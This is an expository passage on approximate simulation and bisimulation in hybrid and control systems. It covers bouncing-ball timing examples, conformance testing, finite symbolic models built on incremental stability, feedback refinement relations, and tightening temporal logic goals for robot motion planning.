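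On the full model, the algorithm for computing the reachable positions did not terminate, so Girard and colleagues stopped it after a number of iterations. The positions computed by then did not rule out that the robot would later go somewhere else. They then computed the reachable set exactly for the simple model with widened guards. The robot always stays within 0.4 of this set, which proves that it never leaves an annulus around the origin.

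### The same modes in both models

The theorem can simplify the equations within each mode but cannot reduce the number of modes. Girard and colleagues include the mode in the output and set the distance between outputs in different modes to infinity, so there is no finite precision between two models in different modes. They also assume that both models have the same jumps, and leave the approximation of modes and jumps to future work.

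If only the continuous output matters, we can omit the mode from the output and use the general definition of approximate simulation. The thermostat then has a simple model with one mode, dz/dt = −z + u, where u can take any value between 10 and 30. To match the thermostat's jumps, this model also needs a step labelled τ that changes nothing. The model simulates the thermostat exactly, but it omits the switching rules that keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees. Its temperature can go anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees, so we cannot use it to prove that the room stays in the narrower range. For systems that jump at random, *Approximations of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* shows how to compute the error from ignoring the jumps.

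### Jumps at slightly different times

Approximate simulation compares outputs at equal times, so a small difference in when two systems jump can cause a large difference between their outputs, as with the two lamps that go on 0.01 seconds apart. If two perfectly elastic balls are dropped at the same time from 1.00 and 1.01 metres, with height and velocity as the output, the first hits the ground after 0.45 seconds and the second about 2 milliseconds later. In between, the first ball is moving up at 4.4 metres per second while the second is still moving down at about the same speed, so their velocities differ by nearly 9 metres per second.

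Starting the balls closer together makes this peak briefer but no lower. When the initial heights are a tenth of a millimetre apart, the peak lasts only 23 microseconds, but the velocities still differ by nearly 9 metres per second. Li and Sanfelice, in *Incremental Graphical Asymptotic Stability for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, show the same effect for balls that lose speed at each bounce. When two balls start at the same height with upward velocities of 3 and 3.1, their velocity difference repeatedly has large peaks.

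We can avoid the peak under the four conditions if we are free to design B. Let A be the elastic ball dropped from 1.00 metres. B falls from 1.01 metres but may bounce at any height between −0.01 and 0.01 metres. B can then bounce at 0.01 metres when A hits the ground, so their velocities are always equal and their heights differ by 0.01 metres. B simulates A with precision 0.01, but it no longer describes a ball on a solid floor. If both systems have fixed guards, as a machine and its existing computer model do, we cannot design B this way and have to change how we compare the systems.

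### Closeness in time and value

Goebel and Teel, in *Results on solution sets to hybrid systems with applications to stability theory*, describe a run by its state x(t, j) at time t after j jumps. At the moment of its first bounce, a ball has two states, x(t, 0) just before the bounce and x(t, 1) just after it. Two runs x and y are ε-close up to time T and jump number J if

- for every state x(t, j) with t ≤ T and j ≤ J, there is a state y(s, j) with |t − s| ≤ ε and ‖x(t, j) − y(s, j)‖ ≤ ε, and
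- the same holds with x and y exchanged.

The times may differ slightly, but both systems must have jumped the same number of times. For the two elastic balls, this means comparing each ball just after its first bounce, which comes 2 milliseconds later for the second ball. Their velocities then differ by only 0.02 metres per second.

Goebel and Teel prove that small changes have small effects over any finite horizon. If K is a compact set of initial states from which every run can continue forever, then for every ε and every horizon (T, J) there is a δ such that each run starting within δ of K is ε-close, up to that horizon, to some run that starts in K. The result also covers small changes to the equations, guards and resets. It requires, among other conditions, that the regions where the system may flow and where it may jump are closed. Sanfelice and Teel's *Dynamical Properties of Hybrid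 Systems Simulators* proves a similar result for computer simulations of hybrid systems.

These theorems apply to many more systems than the four conditions do, but they don't establish how small δ has to be, and they hold only up to a finite horizon. The elastic balls show why the horizon is necessary. The second ball takes 0.5 percent longer for every bounce, so it falls further behind with each one.

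| Bounce | Time of the first ball's bounce | Delay of the second ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 s | 2 ms |
| 3 | 2.3 s | 11 ms |
| 11 | 9.5 s | 47 ms |
| 100 | 90 s | 448 ms |

At the hundredth bounce, the second ball is at the top of its flight when the first hits the ground. No small absolute time tolerance works for every bounce, but a relative tolerance of 0.5 percent does. In *Approximate timed abstractions of hybrid automata*, D'Innocenzo, Julius and colleagues had the same problem when they replaced hybrid systems with models whose only continuous variables are clocks. They found that a finite absolute precision on switching times is not always possible, so they introduced relative measures.

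Goebel and Teel (2026), in *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics with application to simulation*, study where an approximation settles in the long run instead of which run it follows. They show that the set of states it keeps returning to is chain transitive, which roughly means that pieces of true runs, with arbitrarily small gaps between them, can connect any two states in the set.

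Some systems do stay close forever, such as the timers Li and Sanfelice describe, which count down from 1 to 0 and then restart at 1. If two timers start 0.1 apart and we compare them at equal times, their readings differ by 0.9 for a tenth of each cycle. But if we allow a tolerance of 0.1 in both time and value, they are close for all time, because the delay between them never grows.

Balls that lose speed at each bounce are an intermediate case. If a ball keeps 80 percent of its speed at each bounce, it bounces infinitely often in a finite time in the usual model. Balls dropped from 1.00 and 1.01 metres come to rest after 4.06 and 4.08 seconds. Corresponding bounces are never more than about 20 milliseconds apart, so the runs stay close, but the gap does not shrink to zero. Li and Sanfelice's definition of convergence requires the difference in time to vanish too, so these runs do not converge.

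*Incremental Stability of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Biemond, Postoyan and colleagues, 2018) proves that no system that both flows and jumps can have all its runs converge in this strict sense. It proposes two weaker requirements. One compares runs at nearly equal times and lets the numbers of jumps differ, which suits most mechanical systems with impacts. The other compares runs after the same number of jumps and lets the times differ. The balls that come to rest satisfy the second requirement, because their heights and speeds shrink toward zero as the number of bounces grows.

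Counting jumps can also make systems look more different than they are. *Motion Planning for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves that if two finite runs are close over their whole length, they have the same number of jumps.

The same lemma in *Motion Planning for Hybrid Dynamical Systems* limits the difference between their durations to less than ε. A thermostat that switches on, off and on again within a millisecond makes two more jumps than one that switches on once, so the two are not close, even if nobody in the room could feel the difference.

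### A distance that ignores the jump

We can also remove the peak by changing how we measure distance, while still comparing states at equal times. *On the graphical stability of hybrid solutions with non-matching jump times* (Biemond, Postoyan and colleagues, 2019) treats the states just before and just after a jump as the same. A ball about to hit the ground at 4.4 metres per second is then at distance zero from a ball that has just left the ground at 4.4 metres per second. For the two elastic balls, the peak at the first bounce drops from nearly 9 to about 0.03.

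Because this distance compares states at equal times, Lyapunov methods still apply. Biemond and colleagues prove that if nearby runs stay close to a given run in this distance, they also stay close when we allow small differences in time and value. Their proof requires that a jump never lead directly to a state where another jump is possible, and that every run near a guard soon reach it and jump. The second requirement excludes a ball that only grazes a surface, since one run may touch the surface while a nearby run misses it and never jumps.

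The new distance can be small while the velocities are far apart. If a goal forbids upward speeds above 4 metres per second near the ground, a ball rising at 4.4 violates it, while a ball falling at 4.4 satisfies it for now. The new distance between the two balls is still almost zero. A safety margin has to use the same distance that is used to compare the two models.

### Conformance between a model and a machine

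All these methods need equations for both systems, which engineers rarely have for a finished machine. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) therefore adapts Goebel and Teel's definition to testing. It uses separate tolerances, τ for time and ε for value, because a single number rarely suits both seconds and the units of the output. Two systems conform if their outputs stay within these tolerances of each other for every initial condition and every input, up to a chosen duration and number of jumps. If the jumps are not observable, the comparison ignores how many occur.

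A larger τ often permits a smaller ε. If the number of jumps is ignored, a τ of 2 milliseconds requires an ε of almost 9 during the first second of the elastic balls' motion, while with a τ of 3 milliseconds an ε of 0.03 is enough. Abbas and colleagues search for the smallest workable pairs of τ and ε so that an engineer can weigh accuracy against timing.

The method runs both systems on the same inputs and uses optimisation to look for an input that makes their outputs diverge. In one example, an engine's fuel controller, the model uses polynomials in place of the implementation's look-up tables. Finding a violation proves that the systems do not conform, but failing to find one does not prove conformance. The search method, simulated annealing, finds an existing violation with a probability that approaches 1 as the search continues, which is a weaker guarantee than a simulation function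 provides.

Khakpour and Mousavi (2015), in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compare this approach with approximate simulation and point out two more of its restrictions. The approach assumes that each initial condition and input lead to a single output record, so it does not naturally handle nondeterministic models. It also works with sampled outputs, so a test that samples every 10 milliseconds would usually miss the 2-millisecond peak between the balls.

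Conformance is hard to prove directly because it compares whole runs. Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Towards composition of conformant systems*, prove it step by step with the relation of Julius and colleagues, in which the labels of matching steps may differ by a tolerance. Their proof assumes that if every step is within τ, the whole run up to that point is too. Durations alone do not guarantee this, because delays add up. One remedy is to add a clock to each model and pair only states whose clocks differ by at most τ. Abbas and Fainekos also give a small-gain condition under which a feedback loop still conforms to the original after a similar part replaces one of its parts.

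*Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for weakening a goal that depends on timing so that it carries over from one system to the other. But if the comparison ignores the number of jumps, it also allows outputs to change order within the time tolerance. Suppose one machine unlocks a door and opens it a tenth of a second later, while another tries to open the door first and unlocks it a tenth of a second later. If the output is just the current action, the two conform with τ = 0.2 and any positive ε, although only the first machine opens the door.

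## Replacing a continuous system by a finite model

The simple models discussed so far have fewer variables than the full ones but still have infinitely many states. If a model has finitely many, a computer can find a controller by trying every input in every state and discarding the choices that lead to failure. This also works for goals that standard control methods handle badly, such as visiting several regions in a set order. For systems whose runs converge, one can build a finite model with any precision ε, although the number of states soon becomes a problem.

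### Sampling and rounding

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, build the finite model in two steps. They first choose a sampling period τ and hold the input constant during each period. This turns the differential equation into a transition system in which each transition is labeled by an input and takes time τ. Digital controllers similarly read sensors and update outputs at regular intervals.

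The second step is to lay a grid of points over the region of interest. Let r be the rounding error, the largest distance from a state to the nearest grid point. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one variable, neighbouring grid points lie 2r apart. The finite model steps from a grid point q under an input u to the grid point nearest to where the real system would be after time τ. A computer finds this point by simulating the differential equation once, and any numerical error counts as extra rounding. If the region is bounded and we also round the inputs, the model has finitely many states and inputs.

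For example, if dx/dt = −x + u and τ = 1, one step takes x to 0.368x + 0.632u. In the finite model, the next state is this value rounded.

### How contraction absorbs the rounding error

The finite model rounds at every step, so its errors could add up without limit. Incremental stability prevents this. A system is incrementally stable if any two runs x(t) and y(t) under the same input satisfy

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t)

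for some function β(d, t) that increases with the initial distance d and falls to zero as t grows. The same β has to work for every input.

Suppose that a real state x and a grid point q are at most ε apart, and both systems receive the same input for one period. Without rounding, they would then be at most β(ε, τ) apart. Rounding adds at most r, so they are still within ε of each other if

β(ε, τ) + r ≤ ε.

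The argument works in both directions, so the pairs of states at most ε apart form an approximate bisimulation relation. When the inputs are rounded too, the left side gets another term that bounds the effect of a small difference in input over one period.

In the example, β(d, t) = d·e⁻ᵗ. For ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, contraction reduces an error of 0.1 to 0.037, so rounding can add up to 0.063. The grid cells can therefore be 0.126 wide, and 16 of them cover the interval from −1 to 1. This ignores input rounding; an input error of 0.02 would add 0.013 each period, and we would need 20 cells.

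### Searching for a controller

Suppose x has to stay between 0.15 and 0.85 at every sampling time, and the available inputs are −1, 0 and 1. We shrink this region by ε = 0.1 and look for a controller that keeps the finite model between 0.25 and 0.75. If the 16 cells are each 0.125 wide, four of their centres lie in this range. The input −1 leads out of the range from all four. The table gives the next grid point under the other two inputs.

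| Grid point | Next point for u = 0 | Next point for u = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.6875 |
| 0.4375 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 |

The search discards the two middle points because every input from there leads out of the range. The other two points lead to each other, so it keeps them. The controller applies 1 at the lower point and 0 at the upper one, which keeps the real state within 0.1 of one of these points at every sampling time. The state eventually alternates between 0.269 and 0.731. In larger problems, discarding some points can leave others without a usable input, so the search repeats until nothing changes.

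If the search had found no way to keep the finite model between 0.05 and 0.95, which is the original region enlarged by ε, then no controller with these three inputs could keep the real x between 0.15 and 0.85, because the finite model could have stayed within ε of it. Pola and colleagues write that a controller exists for the real system if and only if one exists for the finite model. When ε is positive, this holds only if we adjust the goal in this way, and a narrow band of cases remains undecided. A finer grid makes the band narrower.

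One example is a pendulum with friction, controlled by a torque. Its state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, both between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.25 and a period of 2 seconds, a grid with spacing 0.4 is fine enough, so the finite model has 25 states. However, it needs about 20,000 torque values, because the bound on the effect of input rounding is much less favourable. The task is to swing twice between the angles −0.4 and 0, once between −0.4 and 0.4, and then twice more between −0.4 and 0. A simple search finds a suitable sequence of twelve steps.

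The guarantee is weak for this task. The pendulum counts as being at −0.4 if its angle is between −0.65 and −0.15, and as being at 0 if its angle is between −0.25 and 0.25. These intervals overlap, so a pendulum resting at −0.2 would satisfy the guarantee for the smaller swing. The pendulum does swing as planned in the simulation, but proving that it moves at all would require a smaller ε.

### Switched systems

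For the pendulum, β(d, t) = 6.17·e^(−2.08t)·d. The factor 6.17 allows the difference between two runs to grow about sixfold before it decays. If the period τ is shorter than about 0.88 seconds, β(ε, τ) is larger than ε, and no grid, however fine, satisfies the inequality. A controller designed this way therefore cannot react more often than about once every 0.88 seconds.

Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, remove this restriction by pairing states according to a Lyapunov function V(x, y) of two runs. Unlike the plain distance, V decays from the start, at some rate κ. If V is at least as large as the distance between the states, and rounding by r changes it by at most c·r, a level set of V gives precision ε when

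r ≤ (1 − e^(−κτ))·ε/c.

The initial states impose a second, usually weaker limit on r. Some positive r satisfies both conditions for every sampling period, however short.

The same method also applies to switched systems, in which a controller chooses between a few modes. One example is a converter that raises a direct-current voltage by opening and closing a switch. The controller must keep the current between 1.3 and 1.7 and a rescaled voltage between 5.7 and 5.8, to within the tolerance. The same V works in both modes, but κ is only 0.014, so with a period of 0.5 the rounding error must be at most ε/145.

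A coarse grid gives ε = 2.6, which is useless here because it is several times the width of the region. A grid a hundred times finer, with 1,601 points for the current and 401 for the voltage, gives ε = 0.026 and has 642,001 states in total. Computing the model and the controller together took less than a minute.

Some switched systems are unstable even though every mode is stable, because fast switching can keep adding to the error. For these systems, Girard and colleagues use a separate V for each mode and require a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time, in which the error shrinks by more than a switch can increase it. The finite model also has to record the current mode and the time since the last switch. In their second example, this gives eight states for each of 962,001 grid points, or about 7.7 million states. The computation took only about 130 seconds. To keep the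 model smaller, they suggest making the dwell time part of the goal instead.

### The cost of more variables

Both examples have only two continuous variables. If a system has n variables that each behave like x in dx/dt = −x + u, a grid with 16 cells per variable has 16ⁿ cells. The table gives the number of cells for ε = 0.1 and values between −1 and 1.

| Sampling period | 1 variable | 3 variables | 6 variables |
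| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 106 | 1.2 million | 1.4 trillion |
| 0.5 | 26 | 17,576 | 309 million |
| 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 3 | 11 | 1,331 | 1.8 million |

A longer sampling period leaves more time for contraction, so the grid can be coarser, but the controller then acts less often. The grid needs at least ten cells per variable however long the period is, because the rounding error cannot exceed ε. Halving ε doubles the number of cells per variable, so a grid for six variables has about 64 times as many cells.

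One way to avoid this growth is to build the model without a grid. *Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (2014) gives a grid-free construction for incrementally stable switched systems with random disturbances, along with a criterion for when it produces a smaller model than a grid does. It works because the recent inputs of an incrementally stable system almost determine its state. In the example with period 1, anything that happened more than three periods ago affects x by at most 0.05, so after three periods the last three inputs determine x to within 0.1. If each input can take three values, there are 27 possible sequences of three inputs. The number would be the same for six variables that contract equally fast, as long as there are still three possible inputs. It grows quickly if there are many inputs or the system contracts slowly.

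Another way is to divide the system into parts. Mallik, Schmuck and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems*, build a finite model of each part and treat its neighbours' states as disturbances. They apply this to 200 components with 400 variables in total. At 16 cells per variable, 200 two-variable grids have 51,200 cells in total, while a single 400-variable grid would have about 10⁴⁸¹. Each part has its own controller. Because the controllers do not communicate, each must work for anything the neighbouring parts might do, so the method works well only if the parts affect one another weakly.

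Mallik and colleagues also note that most methods guarantee closeness only at the sampling times. This causes no trouble in the one-variable example, because x moves steadily toward u during each period and so stays between its two sampled values. In a network, however, a part's neighbours keep moving between samples while its finite model treats them as constant. The error can therefore grow between samples, and the method needs a bound on this growth.

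### When runs do not converge

Pola and colleagues prove that the system dx/dt = x has no finite model with a fixed precision ε on the whole real line. There are more real numbers than model states, so some state q must be paired with two different numbers x and y. The system has only one possible step from each number, so when the model takes a step from q, the steps from x and y must both match it. The two resulting numbers are then also paired with the same model state. But the distance between them grows at every step and eventually exceeds 2ε, so the model state's output cannot be within ε of both.

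On a bounded region, errors may not have time to grow this much. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* lets the tolerance vary from place to place. In one of its examples, a number between 1 and 16 doubles at every step. For ε = 1, a model with 16 states is enough. Its cells are 2 wide near 16 and 0.25 wide near 1, so that after three doublings a cell near 1 exactly covers a cell near 16.

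Suppose we need a tolerance of 0.5 near 1 but can accept 3 near 13. A model with a single ε must use 0.5 everywhere, which takes 32 states. With a varying tolerance, 8 states are enough. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the number, a model can cover all numbers above 1. Its cells run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, and doubling maps each cell exactly onto the next.

The paper proves that such models exist for a larger class of systems than the incrementally stable ones. In its experiments, the models had up to 50 percent fewer states than grids based on Lyapunov functions. These results cover only deterministic systems without control inputs, so they help with verification but not yet with designing controllers.

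When a system is subject to disturbances, the controller determines only part of what happens next. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that ordinary approximate bisimulation treats disturbances like control inputs, so a controller that works on the finite model may fail on the full model. The alternating form of the relation instead requires that, for every input of the finite model, the full model has an input such that, whatever the disturbance does, the finite model can match the outcome.

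*Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) uses the alternating form for systems that do not contract. It requires only a known bound on how far two runs can separate within a given time, and this bound may grow. *Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2013) calls this a rather mild assumption and notes that unstable linear systems satisfy it.

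A finite model can compensate for missing contraction by allowing several outcomes. Under each input, a grid point leads to every grid point that the real system might be close to after one period. A controller that works for all these outcomes also works for the real system. The model can match everything the real system does, but it also includes outcomes that never occur, and these can make the search for a controller fail even when one exists.

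In the system dx/dt = x + u, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.27 over a period of 1. With ε and the grid spacing both at 0.1, the construction gives every grid point at least seven possible successors under each input. If the goal is to keep x between −0.2 and 0.2 at the sampling times, the search for a controller must fail, because only five grid points lie in this range. Yet a controller that measures x exactly could apply u = −1.58x and bring x to zero after one period. If ε and the spacing are ten times smaller, the search can succeed.

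Zamani and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle controlled by its speed and steering angle. Two vehicles that start in different places and receive the same commands never converge, so the earlier methods don't apply. The vehicle had to reach a target half a unit wide in a ten-by-ten area with obstacles and then stay there. With ε and the grid spacing both at 0.2, the grid has about 81,000 points, and away from the edges each one has between 64 and 125 successors under each of 49 inputs. The finite model therefore has several hundred million transitions, for a system with three variables. The search found a controller, but Zamani and colleagues name the size of the finite models as the method's current limitation.

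### Proving that no controller exists

A finite model is complete if a failed search for a controller on it proves that the real system has none. According to *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, such models were previously available only for incrementally stable systems. The paper extends them to monotone systems, in which a higher state, input or disturbance never leads to a lower next state. The system dx/dt = x + u is monotone but not incrementally stable, because its trajectories move apart under the same input.

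The method uses two finite models. A controller for the upper one also works for the real system, and if the lower one has no controller, neither does the real system. This works because the system is monotone, so under the same inputs, the runs from a cell's lower and upper corners bound every run that starts in the cell. If the run from the upper corner stays below a limit, so do all the others, and if the run from the lower corner exceeds the limit, so do all the others. When only the lower model has a controller, the method can't determine whether the real system has one. The paper shows how fine the grid must be to make the gap between the two models as small as desired.

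The method requires a goal that lower outputs can never violate, such as keeping a temperature below a limit, or one that higher outputs can never violate. In the first case, the lowest input is always at least as good as any other, so finding one controller is easy. The method is more useful for finding how much higher the input can safely go. It can't handle a goal with limits on both sides, such as keeping x between 0.15 and 0.85.

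### What the controller has to know

*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) raises two practical objections to approximate simulation relations and their alternating forms. A controller carried over from the finite model may need the exact state of the real system, but real sensors give only rounded values. The controller must also contain a copy of the finite model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

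They give a small example for each objection. In the first, a system can reach a goal from either of two states. One state requires input 0 and the other input 1, and the wrong input leaves the system where it is. The finite model merges the two states into one, from which input 0 leads to the goal. An alternating simulation relation permits this, because each real state has some input that works. But a controller that receives only the merged state can't determine which input to use.

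In the second example, the controller has to alternate between inputs 0 and 1 each time the system returns to a certain state. The finite model has two states that correspond to this real state, so a fixed input for each is enough. On the real system, the controller has to keep track of the finite model's state to determine which input comes next.

The second objection also applies to the controller for dx/dt = −x + u. Suppose the finite model is at 0.3125 and the real state is 0.40. They are less than 0.1 apart, so a controller with a copy of the finite model correctly applies u = 1. A controller that only rounded its measurement would get 0.4375, which the search discarded, so it would have no input to apply.

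Reissig and colleagues therefore propose feedback refinement relations. The states of the finite model can be cells that together cover the region, and the relation then pairs each real state x with every cell that contains it. Whenever the finite model allows an input u in a cell that contains x, two conditions must hold:

1. The full model allows the same input u in state x.
2. Every cell that contains a possible next state of x under u is a possible next cell in the finite model.

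With a feedback refinement relation, the controller can find a cell that contains the measured state and look up the input for it, without exact measurements or a copy of the finite model. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) uses these relations for this reason. Reissig and colleagues also prove that the relation must be a feedback refinement relation if every controller for the finite model is to work on the real system in this way.

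The earlier task of keeping x between 0.15 and 0.85 needs only two cells, 0.15 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.85. Input 1 moves every state in the lower cell to between 0.68 and 0.82, which is in the upper cell. Input 0 moves every state in the upper cell to between 0.18 and 0.32, which is in the lower cell. The controller therefore only has to check whether x is above 0.5.

The placement of the cells matters, since the 16 equal cells fail on the same task. For example, input 1 moves states between 0.25 and 0.375 to values between 0.72 and 0.77, so some enter the cell from 0.75 to 0.875, which is partly outside the allowed region. Approximate bisimulation, however, yielded a controller with the same 16 cells.

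Reissig and colleagues show that measurement errors cannot always be modeled as a disturbance that moves the real state. In their example, the controller must apply input 1 in state b and input 0 in state c to reach the goal, but the sensor may confuse the two states. If the error is modeled as a movement of the system, the controller still receives the correct resulting state and always reaches the goal. In reality, the system may stay in c forever while the sensor keeps reporting b.

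If the cells don't overlap, even a tiny measurement error near a boundary can make the sensor report the wrong cell. The solution is to use overlapping cells and require the controller to work for any cell the sensor might report. In the example with two cells, the lower cell can extend up to 0.59 and the upper cell down to 0.41. Both inputs still work throughout their cells, so the controller tolerates a measurement error of up to 0.09.

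Feedback refinement relations require neither incremental stability nor a measure of distance, and chaining them doesn't accumulate tolerances. They are usually the better choice for a controller that has to run on a small processor with imperfect sensors. But they don't guarantee in advance how fine a grid will be good enough, and a controller may still exist even if the search for one fails. For incrementally stable systems, approximate bisimulation lets us determine both a sufficient grid size and whether a controller exists, up to ε.

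Approximate simulation relations also allow the two models to have different inputs and different numbers of variables, so we can simplify a system before laying a grid over it. The robot with inertia has four variables in the plane, but the point it follows has two. With 16 cells per variable, this reduces the grid from 65,536 cells to 256. If the point moves only between neighbouring grid points, at a constant velocity in each period, the finite model describes its steps exactly, so the grid adds nothing to the robot's tolerance of 0.4 metres.

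## What remains of a goal stated as regions and sequences

A safety proof shows only that the output never enters an unsafe set. A delivery robot may also have to visit room A, then room B, while staying out of room C the whole time. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, expresses such goals as formulas with an exact meaning. If a full model follows a simple one within a tolerance ε, we can tighten the formula so that every plan that meets it on the simple model meets the original goal on the full one. However, the tightened goal may be impossible on the simple model even when the full model could meet the original.

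### Goals as formulas

A formula is true or false at each moment of a run. The name of a region, such as A, is true when the output lies in that region. "And", "or" and "not" have their usual meaning, and three more operators refer to the future:

- "Eventually φ" is true if φ is true now or at some later moment.
- "Always φ" is true if φ is true now and at every later moment.
- "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or at some later moment, and φ is true at every moment before that.

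The robot's task then becomes

eventually (A and eventually B) and always not C.

Because of the nesting, the robot must reach B after it has been in A. It may also visit B earlier, unless we add "(not B) until A". We can also specify tasks that never end. For example, "always eventually A" requires the robot to keep returning to A.

### Tightening a formula

Fainekos, Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Hierarchical synthesis of hybrid controllers from temporal logic specifications*, proposed a way to tighten any such formula, and Fainekos and colleagues worked it out in full for the robot with inertia. Tightening shrinks the regions the robot must reach and enlarges the ones it must avoid. To do this, we need to know which regions are which, and a "not" in front of a long formula can make this hard to see. For example, "not eventually (C or D)" means the robot must avoid both C and D, although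 neither has a "not" directly in front of it.

We therefore first push every "not" inward until it stands in front of a region name. "Not eventually φ" becomes "always not φ", "not always φ" becomes "eventually not φ", and "not (φ or ψ)" becomes "not φ and not ψ". In the example, this gives "always (not C and not D)". To rewrite "not (φ until ψ)", we need one more operator, "release", where "φ release ψ" means that ψ must stay true up to and including the moment when φ first becomes true, or forever if φ never does.

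The second step changes what the names mean. Shrinking a region by ε keeps only the points whose whole ε-neighbourhood lies in the region. "A" without a "not" now stands for A shrunk by ε. "Not A" stands for everything outside A, also shrunk by ε, so the robot must stay at least ε away from A. A point closer than ε to the border of A counts as neither in A nor outside it.

Enlarging a polygon by ε in every direction rounds its corners, which is awkward for planners that work with straight edges. Fainekos and colleagues therefore move each edge outward by ε and keep the corners sharp. The resulting region is slightly larger than necessary, since a right-angled corner moves by about 1.41ε instead of ε, but it contains the rounded region, so the guarantee still holds.

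### Why the full model meets the original goal

Let z be a run of the simple model and x a run of the full model, and suppose their outputs are always less than ε apart. Fainekos and colleagues prove that if z meets the tightened formula, x meets the original one. They prove this by induction on the structure of the formula.

For a region name, suppose z's output is in A shrunk by ε at some moment. Every point less than ε from z's output is then in A, including x's output. The same argument works for "not A" if we treat the outside of A as a region. The result for "and" and "or" follows directly from the result for their parts.

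Suppose z meets the tightened version of "φ until ψ". Then z meets the tightened ψ at some moment t and the tightened φ at every moment before t. By the induction hypothesis, x meets the original ψ at t and the original φ at every moment before t, so x meets "φ until ψ". "Eventually" is a special case of "until", and the argument for "release", which includes "always", is similar.

The induction would fail for a "not" in front of a longer formula, because the theorem holds in only one direction. If z is not in the shrunken A, x could still be inside or outside A.

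### A mission for the robot with inertia

In the worked example, the robot moves in a polygonal area about 100 units long and 60 wide, which contains four marked regions. It starts at rest in region 1 and has to visit region 2, then 3, then 4, and finally return to region 1 and stay there, avoiding 2 and 3 on the way back. With W for the whole area, the formula is

always W and eventually (2 and eventually (3 and eventually (4 and ((not 2 and not 3) until always 1)))).

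The simple model is a point with a top speed of 0.5, and the robot can follow it with precision 1 through its interface. The theorem requires the outputs to be strictly less than ε apart, so Fainekos and colleagues set ε just above 1. They divide the shrunken area into convex cells so that all points of a cell lie in the same tightened regions. The resulting graph has 40 cells and 73 connections between neighbouring cells. Four of the cells form a ring around the shrunken region 2 and count as neither inside nor outside it.

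A standard procedure translates the formula into a five-state automaton, which reads the sequence of cells and tracks how much of the mission is complete. The planner pairs each automaton state with each cell and with one extra starting state, which gives 5 · 41 = 205 combined states. It then looks for a short path that completes the mission and can continue forever. The path it finds makes 22 moves between cells and then stays in the last one.

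The point follows this path under a separate control rule for each cell. In every cell but the last, the rule drives the point to the edge shared with the next cell. In the last cell, it drives the point to the centre and keeps it there.

Fainekos and colleagues simulated the mission from the position (35, 20). The robot needs an acceleration of at least 0.5475, and its path is almost identical to that of the simple model, which they attribute to the low speed. In a second simulation, the top speed is 3, and the robot has to alternate between two regions forever without hitting an obstacle in the middle of the area. The precision is 6, so any target less than 12 units wide would disappear, and the robot needs an acceleration of about 3.3. The published path goes around the obstacle between the two regions.

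Both simulations use the same equations as the proof, so they don't test how well those equations describe a real robot. But the planner may choose an ε larger than the interface requires, and Fainekos and colleagues suggest using the difference to cover the robot's size and bounded errors in the model.

### How robustly a run meets its goal

Two runs can meet the same goal by very different margins. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) uses the rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 units of time. A signal that drops to −12 and then peaks at 10.1 within that time follows the rule, but would break it if lowered by 0.2.

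The robustness degree measures the margin by which a run meets or violates the goal. The distance between two runs is the largest difference between their outputs at any moment. If a run meets the goal, its robustness degree is the distance to the nearest run that violates the goal. If it violates the goal, the degree is minus the distance to the nearest run that meets it. When the degree is zero, an arbitrarily small change to the run can change whether it meets the goal.

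If one run stays within ε of another, its degree is at most ε lower than the other's. Suppose z has degree r and x is within ε of z. By the triangle inequality, any run less than r − ε from x is less than r from z, so it meets the goal. The degree of x is therefore at least r − ε. For example, when ε is 1 and the simple model's run has degree 1.5, the full model's run has a margin of at least 0.5 for other errors. If the simple model's run has degree −1.5, the full model's run violates the goal. A degree between −1 and 1 does not by itself determine whether the full model's run meets the goal.

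Computing the degree exactly is usually impractical, because it requires the set of all runs that meet the goal. Fainekos and Pappas instead estimate it from the formula. For a region name, the estimate is the distance from the output to the region's border, made negative if the output is outside. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "until" combines the two. They prove that the estimate never overstates the margin.

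Apart from borderline cases, a run meets the tightened formula when its estimate is at least ε, because tightening and the estimate both measure depth inside each region and combine the results in the same way. So if the estimate is lower than the true degree, tightening may reject a run that is safe.

### The wording of a goal matters

Fainekos and Pappas give an example in which the output stays at 0 and the goal is to be always in (−1, 2) or in (−2, 1). Together the two intervals cover (−2, 2), so the robustness degree is 2. But the estimate is only 1, because 0 is 1 away from the nearest border of each interval. Shrinking the intervals by ε = 1.5 leaves only the points 0.5 and −0.5, so the run fails the tightened goal. If we name the whole interval (−2, 2) as one region, shrinking it by the same amount leaves −0.5 to 0.5, and the run passes.

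In a more extreme example, the goal is for the value to be either at least 0 or at most 0 at every moment. Every run meets this goal, yet a run that stays at 0 has an estimate of 0.

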